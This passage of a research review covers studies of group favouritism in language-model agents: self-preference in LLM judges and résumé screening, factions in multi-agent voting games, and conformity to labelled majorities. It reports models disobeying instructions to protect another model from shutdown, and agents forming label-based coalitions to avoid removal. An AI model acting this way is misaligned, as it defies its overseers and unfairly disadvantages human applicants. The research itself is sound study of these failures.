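The agents' actions did not always match their statements. In one version, Chen added a neutral third team and let agents spend 3 of their 10 points to change teams. On fourteen of the fifteen models, 92 to 100 per cent of agents betrayed by their own group spent the points to leave. When members of the other group persecuted them, no GPT-4.1 agents said they would leave, but all of them spent the points to do so.

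Chen then compared four endings. In one, nothing further happened. In the others, the two persecutors apologised, the persecutors returned the points they had taken, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. These were the scores fifteen rounds after the betrayal ended:

| Ending | GPT-4.1, identification | GPT-5.6 Terra, identification | GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.1 | −1.3 | 2.3 |
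| Apology | −0.9 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| Points returned | −0.9 | 0.3 | 6.9 |
| Public reprimand | 0.3 | 1.6 | 9.3 |

The reprimand worked best on fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models, and it also restored victims' identification with the group on the three Claude models. Apologising and returning the points helped about equally. On the stronger models, victims still gave the persecutors almost nothing under all four endings, even where their identification with the group recovered.

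Chen argues that conformity predicts this result, because a reprimand shows what the group approves of. A simpler explanation also fits. The rest of the group had gone along with the persecution, so the victim had reason to distrust all of them. A reprimand from those members showed that they had changed sides, whereas an apology came only from the two persecutors. If the rest of the group had not known about the persecution, a reprimand might have added less.

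A scandal involving one member had a much narrower effect. When an insider in Chen's script was caught cheating, the cheat's share fell to zero on fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models. Favouritism towards other insiders changed by less than 1 point on fourteen of them. Still, on fourteen of the OpenAI models, between 96 and 100 per cent of agents gave up a point to disown the cheat publicly. Every Claude Haiku 4.5 agent did the same, but only 12 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents and no Opus agents did.

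One of Chen's predictions failed. If agents copy what they see their group do, seeing an insider win a prize and share it with the group should make them more generous to other insiders. But on every OpenAI model except the two smallest, the points agents gave to other insiders changed by no more than 0.15. Sharing improved only how agents treated the winner. On GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, a winner who had cheated received nothing from other agents, but one who had cheated and then shared the prize received 5.6 points.

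Chen argues that a single act changes one member's reputation, while agents infer a norm from repeated behaviour. But the reprimand was also a single event, and it changed how agents treated the whole group. The results may differ because several members took part in the reprimand, while only one shared a prize. Having several winners share their prizes at once would test this.

### Are the models repeating what they have read?

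Tajfel's experiments are famous, so language models' training data probably includes descriptions of them. A model in a similar experiment might therefore favour its group because it is reproducing the behaviour of the people in those descriptions.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made this criticism of a different experiment. In that experiment, pairs of agents earned points by choosing the same word, and whole populations came to share one. Barrie and Törnberg showed the instructions to fourteen models and asked what the set-up resembled. Most correctly identified it as a coordination game in which the best move is to repeat a successful choice. An experimenter who sees agents converge therefore cannot tell whether they have developed a convention or are reproducing a known result. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising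 the game would help, because a model can still recognise its structure, so they suggest inventing a completely new game.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), by the researchers who ran the word game, points out that knowing the game does not tell an agent which word will win. The models also believed that they were playing with a single partner. If each pair had kept the first word that worked, different pairs would have settled on different words and the population would not have agreed on one. The reply accepts that leakage is a greater problem in games with a well-known outcome, and the minimal-group experiment is one of these.

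Chen's reply relies on the scripted histories. A model reciting the textbook result would favour its own group, but these models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. This is a good argument against simple recitation, but a weaker one against the possibility that the models learned a more general lesson from the same literature, such as that people copy their group or return favours. A model that had learned either lesson would also reverse its favouritism when the script changed.

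Recognising an experiment can also make a model conform when it otherwise would not. In Solomon Asch's experiment, about a third of people agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* repeats this with five scripted peers. When the instructions described an ordinary group task, gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority. When they named the Asch experiment, it followed the majority 83 per cent of the time, and in some answers it stated the correct length before giving the wrong one. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either case.

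*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises research on simulated societies more broadly, based on an audit of 576 studies. It sets six requirements, including that agents really interact, that their instructions do not steer them towards the expected result, and that they do not know what the experiment is testing. About 91 per cent of the studies broke at least one requirement. Six recent models identified the experiment from its instructions in 65 per cent of cases.

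The audit repeated a study on following the crowd in which the prompt listed how many peers had chosen each answer. When agents had to work out one another's views from a discussion, they changed their answers less often. Chen's scripted histories also give the agent a clear record of what others did, so the results may overstate how readily agents would copy behaviour they had to infer from ordinary messages.

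However, *The PIMMUR Principles* covers simulations used to make claims about people, and explicitly excludes studies of how groups of machines behave. Most of Chen's conclusions are about the agents themselves. If a model favours its team because it learned from books that people do so, the outsider still loses the points. The criticism applies more strongly to Chen's comparisons with human groups, and to any assumption that the same agents would favour their own group in work that doesn't resemble an experiment.

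Point-sharing is a narrow basis for that assumption, because there is no correct way to divide the points and an agent has little to go on except labels and past behaviour. Most tasks give it better evidence, and the models in the line-length test ignored a unanimous group when they could see the answer for themselves. On harder questions, however, a correct answer from an outsider can make models more likely to follow their own group's wrong answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, the rate at which models followed their own group's wrong majority rose from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent when one outsider gave the right answer.

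## Do AI systems side with their own model, or with AI over humans?

The group names in Lee's and Chen's experiments were meaningless, but agents that run on the same model do have things in common. They tend to write alike, know the same things and make the same mistakes. An agent may therefore prefer its own model's work for reasons unrelated to loyalty.

Suppose an AI assistant screening job applications picks one written by a copy of itself over one written by a person. It may prefer the style, which is close to its own. It may have recognised the text as its own output, which is an ability rather than a bias, although it can lead to one. Or it may favour the author for being the same model, or for being an AI, in which case it would pick that application whatever the style. Only favouring the author is group loyalty. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter can hide the authors'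 names or put false ones on the texts.

### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five language models to recommend one of two products, scientific papers or films. Each pair consisted of two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a language model. The instructions did not identify the writers, and the models saw each pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants also chose between some of the same texts.

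| Share of choices for the AI's description | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 text | 36% | 89% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 text | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, GPT-4 text | 61% | 78% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 text | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-4 text | 58% | 70% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 text | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues count only the gap between the columns as bias, because if people liked the AI's text as much as the models did, the text might simply be better. The gap is large for products and absent for films that GPT-3.5 described. Only six people judged each type of item, so the human figures are rough. People's taste is not a neutral measure of quality, but an assistant that shops for someone should share that person's taste.

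The models' preference may be stronger than the table suggests, because some of them tended to pick whichever text came first. If a model picks the first text 80 per cent of the time regardless of who wrote it, and picks the AI's text in 90 per cent of the remaining cases, it picks the AI's text only 58 per cent of the time overall.

Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", where people would have to pay for AI writing tools to avoid discrimination by AI models. That could happen whether or not the models' bias comes from kinship with the text's author.

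All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Because each model both wrote descriptions and chose between them, the data can also show whether models favoured their own descriptions over other models'. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this and found almost no sign of it. For products, the models chose the AI's description over the human one 78.8 per cent of the time when they had written it themselves, and 77.5 per cent when another model had. Across all three types of item, the difference was 1.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The data would very probably have revealed a difference of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3.

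What mattered much more was which model had written the text. All five models liked GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, and all five were less keen on GPT-3.5's. Żatuchin concludes that the models have a taste in common, and that nothing in these data shows them favouring their own prose. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest.)

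### Hiring

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. They had language models write a new version of the summary at the top of each résumé, then asked the models which of two summaries of the same candidate was stronger.

The five larger models preferred their own summaries to human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points, after adjustments for length, tone, vocabulary and other features of the writing. GPT-4o's 82-point preference means that it would choose its own summary in about 91 per cent of equally good pairs and the human one in about 9 per cent. The adjustments cannot capture everything that makes a summary good, so Xu and colleagues also recruited people to judge some of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 still consistently chose their own summaries,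 even when the judges preferred the human-written one.

This preference largely disappeared when the other summary came from another model, so "self-preference" is a misleading name for it. After the same adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 still preferred its own summaries to Llama's by 15.5 points and to GPT-4o's by 12, but Llama showed little preference either way, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When human judgements were the measure of quality, none of the three had a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's.

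Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, an evaluator model picked four of ten résumés. These came from five candidates, each with two versions of their résumé, one with the original summary and one with a summary written by the evaluator. An unbiased evaluator would pick two of each kind on average. Candidates who used the evaluator's model were between 23 and 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and car repair.

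The simulation did not include summaries by any other model. Because the evaluators only weakly distinguished their own summaries from those of other models, a candidate who used a rival's chatbot might have gained nearly as much. In that case, the candidates at a disadvantage would be those who wrote their summaries themselves.

### Recognition or familiarity?

There are two competing explanations for why a model would prefer its own text when it hasn't been told who wrote it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that models prefer their own writing because they recognise it. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. Without special training, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and the other two models with 73.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

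The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both became more than 90 per cent accurate. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear.

This result might only reflect a habit from training. The models had learned to pick their own summary from a pair, so they may have kept doing so when asked to pick the better one. But models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. Panickssery and colleagues accept that a correlation cannot prove that recognition causes the preference. They use "self" only to mean the same underlying model, and do not claim that a model has any notion of itself.

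The rival explanation is familiarity, which Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, also from 2024. As Żatuchin summarises their result, models gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever had written it. A text has low perplexity for a model when the model would have expected most of its words. A model builds its own text from words it considers likely, so that text usually has low perplexity for it. A model could therefore prefer its own work without being able to recognise it.

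Familiarity fits the product-description results better than recognition does. A model that relied on recognition should have liked its own descriptions best, whereas models that learned from similar material could well find each other's prose predictable. But familiarity does not account for all self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared how judges treated their own and other models' outputs at similar levels of perplexity, using a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on a coding test, but only 1.03 on questions about health. When a judge correctly identified an output in the coding test as its own, the ratio was 1.88. Recognition may add to the effect of familiarity on that test, although the outputs a judge recognises may also be the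 ones most typical of its style.

Xu and colleagues favour the explanation that models recognise their own writing, and they tried two remedies aimed at this. In the first, they told the evaluators not to consider whether a person or an AI had written a résumé. This lowered Llama's preference for its own summaries over human ones from 79 to 30 per cent, GPT-4o's from 82 to 61 and DeepSeek's from 72 to 60. But the instruction did not mention the evaluator's own writing, so the drop shows at most that evaluators had been responding to signs of AI authorship in general. The second remedy was a majority vote with two small models that had little self-preference, which cut GPT-4o's figure to 30 per cent. This is even weaker evidence about the cause, because replacing the small models with two coin tosses would have halved the bias, to 41 per cent.

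### Judges that like their own answers

Newer models still tend to rate their own work highly, partly because some of it is good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that simply counting how often a model picks its own answer cannot separate bias from quality. According to Żatuchin, when they gave 20 judges pairs of equally good answers, eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

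*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a model acting as judge ranks its own answer to a medical question with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. The judges also ranked answers from other models in their own family higher, by about the same margin.

Shared knowledge and errors explain a judge's generosity towards models from its own family more simply than loyalty does. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, by about 8 per cent, whereas loyalty should have increased it. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer itself is unlikely to detect the mistake. Hiding the models' names does not remove this source of bias, or a judge's preference for a certain style.

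Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the models' own writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200. Every element was a ready-made sentence about an event, a character, a setting or a style, so the models wrote nothing themselves. A simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection 50.7 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance.

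The same models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing where they came from. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average, but some selections were popular with nearly every judge, including the judge that had made them. Chae and colleagues adjusted for this and for how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points. (With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, though another analysis of all ten found no significant effect.)

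### What happens when the author has a label

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model", and half of these labels were false. Selections labeled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average and the others about 4.5, and it made no difference which model had really chosen the elements. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own.

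In the research on AI judges, this result is the closest to the minimal-group result. The researchers had matched the selections for quality, so the label carried no information about it, and no model's name appeared, so a developer's reputation cannot explain the gap. Panickssery and colleagues had seen a similar effect in one of their two sets of news articles, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even when the researchers had swapped the names. The effect was not clear in the other set, or with Llama 2.

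The favouritism that Chae and colleagues found does not extend to AI in general, though, because labelling work as coming from "another language model" lowered its scores. To test whether judges prefer AI to humans, an experiment would need to label some of the work as a human's.

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in ninety-nine styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions in 30 of the styles, then asked 556 people and 13 language models whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version suited the style better.

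| Share of choices for GPT-4's version | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Labels swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Both people and models preferred whatever they thought a human had written, but the models' preference was much stronger. Swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7. In a second experiment, 14 models judged versions written by themselves and one another, and the effect was 25.8 points. Plain labels such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" produced similar results, so the effect did not depend on Queneau's fame.

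One of the exercises forbids the letter "e". GPT-4's attempt contained nine, but some models praised it for following the rule. The models chose it 28.9 per cent of the time when it was correctly labelled and 63.9 per cent of the time when they thought a human had written it.

At least for literary writing, models rate a text lower when they learn that an AI wrote it, whereas a judge loyal to AI would rate it higher. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed a human prejudice against artificial creativity during training. If so, the bias may be weaker or reversed in areas where people expect machines to do better, such as arithmetic. The finding still casts doubt on any reading of the product and hiring results as solidarity, because the models in those experiments preferred AI prose without learning who had written it.

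### Playing against oneself

Dealing with another agent differs from judging a text because the agent's own decisions also matter. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a two-player public goods game over 20 rounds. Each player received 10 new points per round, and the pot was multiplied by 1.6. The instructions described the opponent either as another AI agent or by the model's own name. In the first two experiments, the own-name description was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3.

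Some models also had an instruction to put collective welfare first, and others to maximise their own points. The table shows how the average contribution in the first experiment changed when the opponent had the model's own name. It covers games where both players had the same instruction.

| | Collective | Neutral | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
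| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |

Models with the collective instruction contributed less to a supposed copy of themselves, while those with the selfish instruction contributed more. Models with neutral instructions changed their contributions little. When the two players had different instructions, GPT-4o, Claude and Qwen3 mostly followed the same pattern, but Llama did not.

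Loyalty to one's own model should raise contributions under every instruction. So should the argument for cooperating with copies, since when both copies give a point, each gets 1.6 back. Neither explains why models instructed to care about the common good gave less.

A more mundane explanation is that the own-name version weakened whatever instruction the model had. Players already giving almost everything or almost nothing would then move towards the middle, since they had little room to move the other way. The order of the prompt makes this more plausible, because the instruction about what to prioritise came first when the opponent was "another AI agent", but came after the sentence about the opponent when the opponent had the model's own name.

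It is also doubtful that the models understood they were supposed to be playing themselves. Del Giudice and colleagues found that models often cannot name their own family, and Claude Sonnet 4 once saw its own name and reasoned that "this suggests I'm playing against another AI".

In the second experiment, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and no longer asked for reasoning. The changes shrank to less than 0.7 points in games where both players had the same instruction. GPT-4o and Claude now gave less to their namesake in seven of the nine combinations of instructions, including most of those in which they were selfish.

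In the third experiment, four real copies of one model played together under the same instruction. The collective instruction now had the reverse effect, with Claude giving up to 2.5 points more per round when it saw its own name and Llama up to 1.5 more. Under the selfish instruction, Qwen3 gave up to 2.5 points more, Llama gave less and Claude did not change significantly. GPT-4o showed no significant change under any instruction.

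A model's own name can therefore alter how it plays, but not in a consistent direction. The model's expectations of its opponent may matter more. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which cooperation depended on whether agents expected the other player to reason as they did, rather than on whether it was the same model.

### When the other group is human

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* tests most directly whether agents side with AI against humans. Its 64 agents belonged to two groups and divided points between two recipients by choosing one of thirteen columns in a matrix, as the schoolboys in Tajfel's experiments did. When both recipients came from the same group, the agents mostly chose columns near the middle. When one was an insider and the other an outsider, they shifted towards columns that favoured the insider, whether each point for the insider took two points, one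 point or half a point from the outsider.

Unlike the matrix Tajfel found most revealing, these matrices never required an agent to give its own side fewer points to stay ahead of the other side. The agents may have wanted to help insiders, beat outsiders, or both.

When the researchers then told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the favouritism disappeared with all three kinds of matrix, and the agents divided the points about as evenly as they did within their own group. This depended on the agents believing that the other group was human.

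If the agents had been loyal to AI as a group, their bias should have grown at this point, because the outsiders now differed from them in kind as well as in name. The researchers attribute the change to a norm, learned in training, of treating humans well. The agents had no reason to break this norm when dividing points, since they kept none for themselves. An agent might behave differently if being fair to a human meant giving up something of its own or failing at its task.

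The evidence for loyalty to AI in general is weak. Models often prefer AI prose to human prose, but a shared taste explains most of that preference, and labelling the author as an AI can reverse it. There is better evidence that models favour work they believe to be their own over work by others, including other AI systems.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that eight models sometimes disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model from shutdown, but their motive is unclear. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". If it is solidarity, the models would be expected to do more to protect another AI than to protect a person with as much to lose.

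## What does group identity cost a team that shares one goal?

In most of the experiments so far, agents that favoured their own group disadvantaged outsiders, for example by withholding points or passing over a good résumé. A team whose members all want the same result has nothing to divide. If its agents favour their own group, nobody gains, and the team may take longer to agree or settle on a wrong answer.

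### Electing a leader and removing colleagues

Del Giudice and colleagues, whose team of nine agents got the telescope question wrong, also measured lost time in two simpler games. The teams had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five families of open models. Some teams had equal numbers from each family, and others had one larger family (for example, a team of nine split 4, 3 and 2).

In Leader Election, every agent votes for one team member each round, possibly itself. The team succeeds if a single candidate gets three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, every agent votes to remove a colleague, who leaves the game if about two thirds of the remaining agents agree. The team wins if it shrinks to a set size of two to five agents within 20 rounds (30 for teams of 25). In both games, each agent also writes to two colleagues per round and reads only the messages addressed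 to it.

Neither game has a right answer, and the rules don't reward agents for backing their own model family. The researchers ran each set-up 50 times under each of three conditions. In the unlabelled condition, agents knew one another only by number. In the labelled condition, they also saw everyone's true model family. In the mislabelled condition, they saw shuffled, false family labels.

### Finding the factions

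To test for factionalism, Del Giudice and colleagues turned each run into a network. For example, if agent 1 writes its vote to agent 2 in five rounds, and agent 2 casts the same vote in the following round three of those times, the link from agent 1 to agent 2 has a strength of 0.6.

The researchers first compared links between agents that shared a label with links between agents that didn't. In evenly divided teams of nine with true labels, links within a family were 2.5 times as strong as links between families in Leader Election, and 4.7 times as strong in Exclusion. This is homophily, but it does not prove that the team has split into camps. They therefore ran a standard program that, without using the labels, finds communities of agents whose votes match one another's much more than anyone else's. A score then compares these communities with the labels. It is about 0 if the two are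 unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

| Match between communities and labels | No labels | True families | Shuffled families | Shuffled colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 0.02–0.08 | 0.24–0.53 | 0.18–0.35 | 0.18–0.31 |
| Exclusion | 0.02–0.08 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.55–0.69 | 0.72–0.95 |

(For teams without labels, the score compares the communities with the agents' real families.)

An experiment counted as factional only if it passed four statistical tests, two for homophily and two for communities. All 24 experiments with true or shuffled family labels passed, and none of the 12 without labels did. When the labels were false, the communities usually bore little relation to the real families. The exceptions were the teams of nine with families of 4, 3 and 2, where giving every agent a false label always gives all the members of one family the same label.

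In Exclusion, teams split along colours even more neatly than along shuffled family names, although the colours carried no reputation.

The link measure does not separate whom agents talk to from whom they believe, because it counts a pair of agents that never made contact as having no agreement. If agents wrote to every colleague with their own label but to only half of the others, and persuaded everyone they wrote to equally well, links within a label would come out twice as strong as links between labels.

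Del Giudice and colleagues also took the prompts that agents had received during the games and calculated how likely each model was to copy each teammate's vote. When labels were visible, models were more likely to copy teammates who shared their label, even if it was false. Models found messages from their real family slightly more predictable, but this was true with or without labels. Familiar writing therefore does not explain the effect of labels, though it may explain why models like AI-written text.

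### What the split cost

| | Success, no labels | Success, true labels | Rounds, no labels | Rounds, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 agents | 100% | 96% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Leader Election, 12 agents | 99% | 86% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| Leader Election, 25 agents | 99% | 84% | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| Exclusion, 9 agents | 100% | 89% | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Exclusion, 12 agents | 82.5% | 50% | 17.3 | 18.8 |
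| Exclusion, 25 agents | 8% | 0% | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| Science questions, 9 agents | 82% | 75% | 8.4 | 11.0 |
| Science questions, 12 agents | 72% | 64% | 12.6 | 14.5 |

Del Giudice and colleagues report that labels lowered the average success rate in the two games from 96 to 81 per cent. Labelled teams also needed about 30 per cent more rounds and produced 55 per cent more tokens, the small units of text that developers usually charge for. The success rates leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which teams almost always lost with or without labels. Including it would lower the averages to 81 per cent without labels and 67 per cent with them.

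The deadline caused much of the largest drop, which was in Exclusion with 12 agents. Those teams had to remove nine or ten colleagues in 20 rounds, and they averaged more than 17 rounds even without labels. A short delay therefore made many of them fail, and some would probably have won with a few more rounds. Teams without labels usually finished Leader Election in seven or eight rounds, so a team that missed the deadline in that game had been stuck for a long time.

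Language-model agents have trouble agreeing even without group labels. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of agents could agree on a number in which none had a stake. The groups could not do this reliably, even when no agent was trying to sabotage them, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were stalls and timeouts. Group labels seem to make this problem worse.

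The science questions come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. As in the telescope case, teams answered them by electing a representative. Teams with visible labels again split into factions and succeeded less often. Some of these teams failed by answering incorrectly, and others failed because they never elected anyone.

In one run on a chemistry question, a GPT-OSS model falsely labeled as Gemma had the right answer and kept it. It voted for a colleague who had also answered correctly, but the reason it gave was that the colleague "is also Gemma, similar to me". The team never elected a leader, so the correct answers did not count.

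### Loyalty or a convenient cue?

Agents in Leader Election must all pick the same candidate, but the candidates are equally suitable, so the agents have almost no basis for choosing one. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people solve such problems by choosing an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. For example, when two people are offered a prize for naming the same number between 1 and 100, they often say 1, 50 or 100.

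*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on problems of this kind and found that they often did as well as people. The models relied heavily on superficial cues, such as the order of the options. Longer reasoning did not help, and one model often wrote an elaborate justification before choosing the first option on the list. An agent could also use a family label as a superficial cue, without any loyalty to the family.

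Agents seem to have looked for their own label rather than the one that stood out most. Labels delayed agreement by about the same amount whether or not one family was the largest. If agents had used the labels as a focal point, which directs everyone to the same option, they might all have backed someone from the largest family and agreed sooner.

The agents may still have used the labels only to find allies. In the first round of one Exclusion game, a GPT-OSS model with a Nemotron label wrote that it did not know the others' strategies, so "we can try to coordinate removal with other Nemotron agents". An agent can follow this plan without caring about Nemotron models, as long as it expects others with the label to think the same way. This resembles Yamagishi's explanation of favouritism in people.

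If agents use labels only because they lack a better cue, they should split less clearly when they have a better cue. On the science questions, they could compare answers. Teams of nine split less clearly on these questions than in Leader Election (0.28 to 0.40, compared with 0.43 to 0.53), but teams of 12 split just as clearly. The questions were hard and the messages only a sentence or two long, so the answers may have been a weak cue.

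A mixed team may not find a better cue by itself once the labels are removed. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) tested seven models on dividing up goals without discussion and found that some were much better at agreeing than others.

The instructions may also have given agents a reason to take sides. The winner of Leader Election would speak to humans on the group's behalf and pass on their orders, so an agent might care who won, even though Del Giudice and colleagues describe their games as having no stakes. A Qwen model with a Nemotron label campaigned for the job as a "neutral baseline" between the GPT and Qwen camps. Teams also split in the science version, which did not mention talking to humans, so the leader's role can only be part of the explanation.

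The more serious problem with Exclusion is that its win condition makes a family the obvious size for a coalition. A team wins when the number of agents left is no larger than its smallest family was at the start. The researchers chose this number so that any family could supply the survivors. In a team with four families of three, an agent that wants to stay in the game can see that it and its two relatives would exactly fill the three remaining places. The instructions don't make clear whether "You WIN" includes agents that the team has already removed. One agent proposed removing a GPT agent first, to cut that family from three members to two and leave "all other factions at 3".

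Such coalitions could explain why teams split more sharply in Exclusion than in Leader Election. Researchers could test this by setting a winning number that matches no family, or by having teams remove only two or three agents, so that most survive regardless. Teams also split in Leader Election, which has no comparable rule, so the winning number probably strengthened factions in Exclusion without being the only cause.

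### Following the wrong majority

A team can be more accurate than any of its members, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five agents each have a 70 per cent chance of being right and decide independently. A majority vote is then right about 84 per cent of the time. If three agents share a label and two of those always copy the third, the third agent decides every vote, and the team is right only 70 per cent of the time.

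*LLMs Trust Their Own* warns of this danger and measures how much labels affect copying. The researchers tested twelve open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks that included exam questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line-comparison test. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a new conversation, along with scripted answers from seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option. The conformity rate is the share of these cases in which the model switched to that option.

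Without any group labels, the rate was 13.3 per cent. The labels changed it as follows:

| Groups | Wrong majority from own group | Wrong majority from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

(The figures of 14 and 3 per cent given earlier for the coloured groups count every trial equally, whereas these give every model and task the same weight.)

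On average, labels did more to make models ignore outsiders than to make them follow insiders. Because the majority in this experiment was always wrong, ignoring outsiders made the models more accurate. Colleagues in a real team are often right, so a model that discounted their answers because of their label would miss good ones. The experiment cannot show how much accuracy a typical team would lose this way.

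*Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990) found a much stronger effect in people. Participants publicly agreed with a wrong majority 58 per cent of the time when it came from their own group, and 8 per cent when it came from another group. Asch's rate of about 32 per cent for people without group labels falls in between, but it comes from a separate experiment. *The power of social influence*, a replication of Asch's work, notes that his participants lost nothing by being wrong, which might have made them readier to conform. Studies that paid people for correct answers have produced mixed results on whether money reduces conformity.

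### The colleague who was right

People resist a wrong majority much more easily when somebody else does so first. In Asch's experiment, conformity fell to about 5.5 per cent when one other participant gave the right answer. Among the models, average conformity was 14.1 per cent when one of the seven unlabelled peers gave the right answer, not significantly different from the 13.3 per cent when none did. The four largest models conformed slightly less, and five of the smaller ones conformed more.

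With labels, the effect depended on which group the dissenter came from:

| | Nobody dissents | An insider gives the right answer | An outsider gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority from own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Wrong majority from other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The outsider replaced one of the seven wrong peers, which weakened the evidence for the wrong answer, yet models followed that answer more often. One possible reason is that a single outsider makes the other six peers look like a group the model belongs to, whereas a label that every peer shares distinguishes nobody. In a team that mixes models from several companies, the agent that spots a mistake may well be an outsider to the agents that made it.

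Labels that implied approval had a larger effect than plain group names. The researchers described some peers as "safety-audited" or "safety-aligned" and others as lacking this status. When a model had the same status as the wrong majority, it conformed 23.5 per cent of the time. When one peer without the status gave the right answer, conformity rose to 35.8 per cent, the highest rate in the study. Safety training has little to do with exam questions, and the models had no way to check the labels.

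### Human colleagues

Models discounted other outsiders, but not a majority of humans. Their rate of conformity to the humans, 11.8 per cent, was not significantly below the 13.3 per cent for unlabelled peers. This fits the earlier experiment in which agents stopped favouring their own group once they believed the outsiders were human. The researchers suggest that training may teach models to defer to people. They also offer a simpler explanation: the models may have assumed the unlabelled "participants" in a study were human, so the human label made no difference.

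Models still followed a wrong majority of AI assistants more often than a wrong majority of humans. This could be loyalty to AI, but the models might also have predicted that AI assistants would do better than people on exam questions. A single correct human did little to prevent conformity, which rose from 17.4 to 20.0 per cent when one human gave the correct answer and six AI assistants gave a wrong one.

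### Does reasoning help?

In all of these tests, the models had to answer immediately. When the researchers asked them to explain their reasoning first, conformity without labels fell from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent. It was 8.1 per cent when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and 5.6 per cent when it came from another group. An outsider with the right answer no longer increased conformity, and a lone human with the right answer now lowered conformity to a majority of AI assistants from 8.1 to 6.9 per cent.

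Reasoning narrowed the gap between insiders and outsiders from 9.1 to 2.4 percentage points. The researchers conclude that it neutralises most of the effect of group identity, because neither 8.1 nor 5.6 per cent differs significantly from 6.7. But those two rates still differ significantly from each other, so reasoning did not close the gap.

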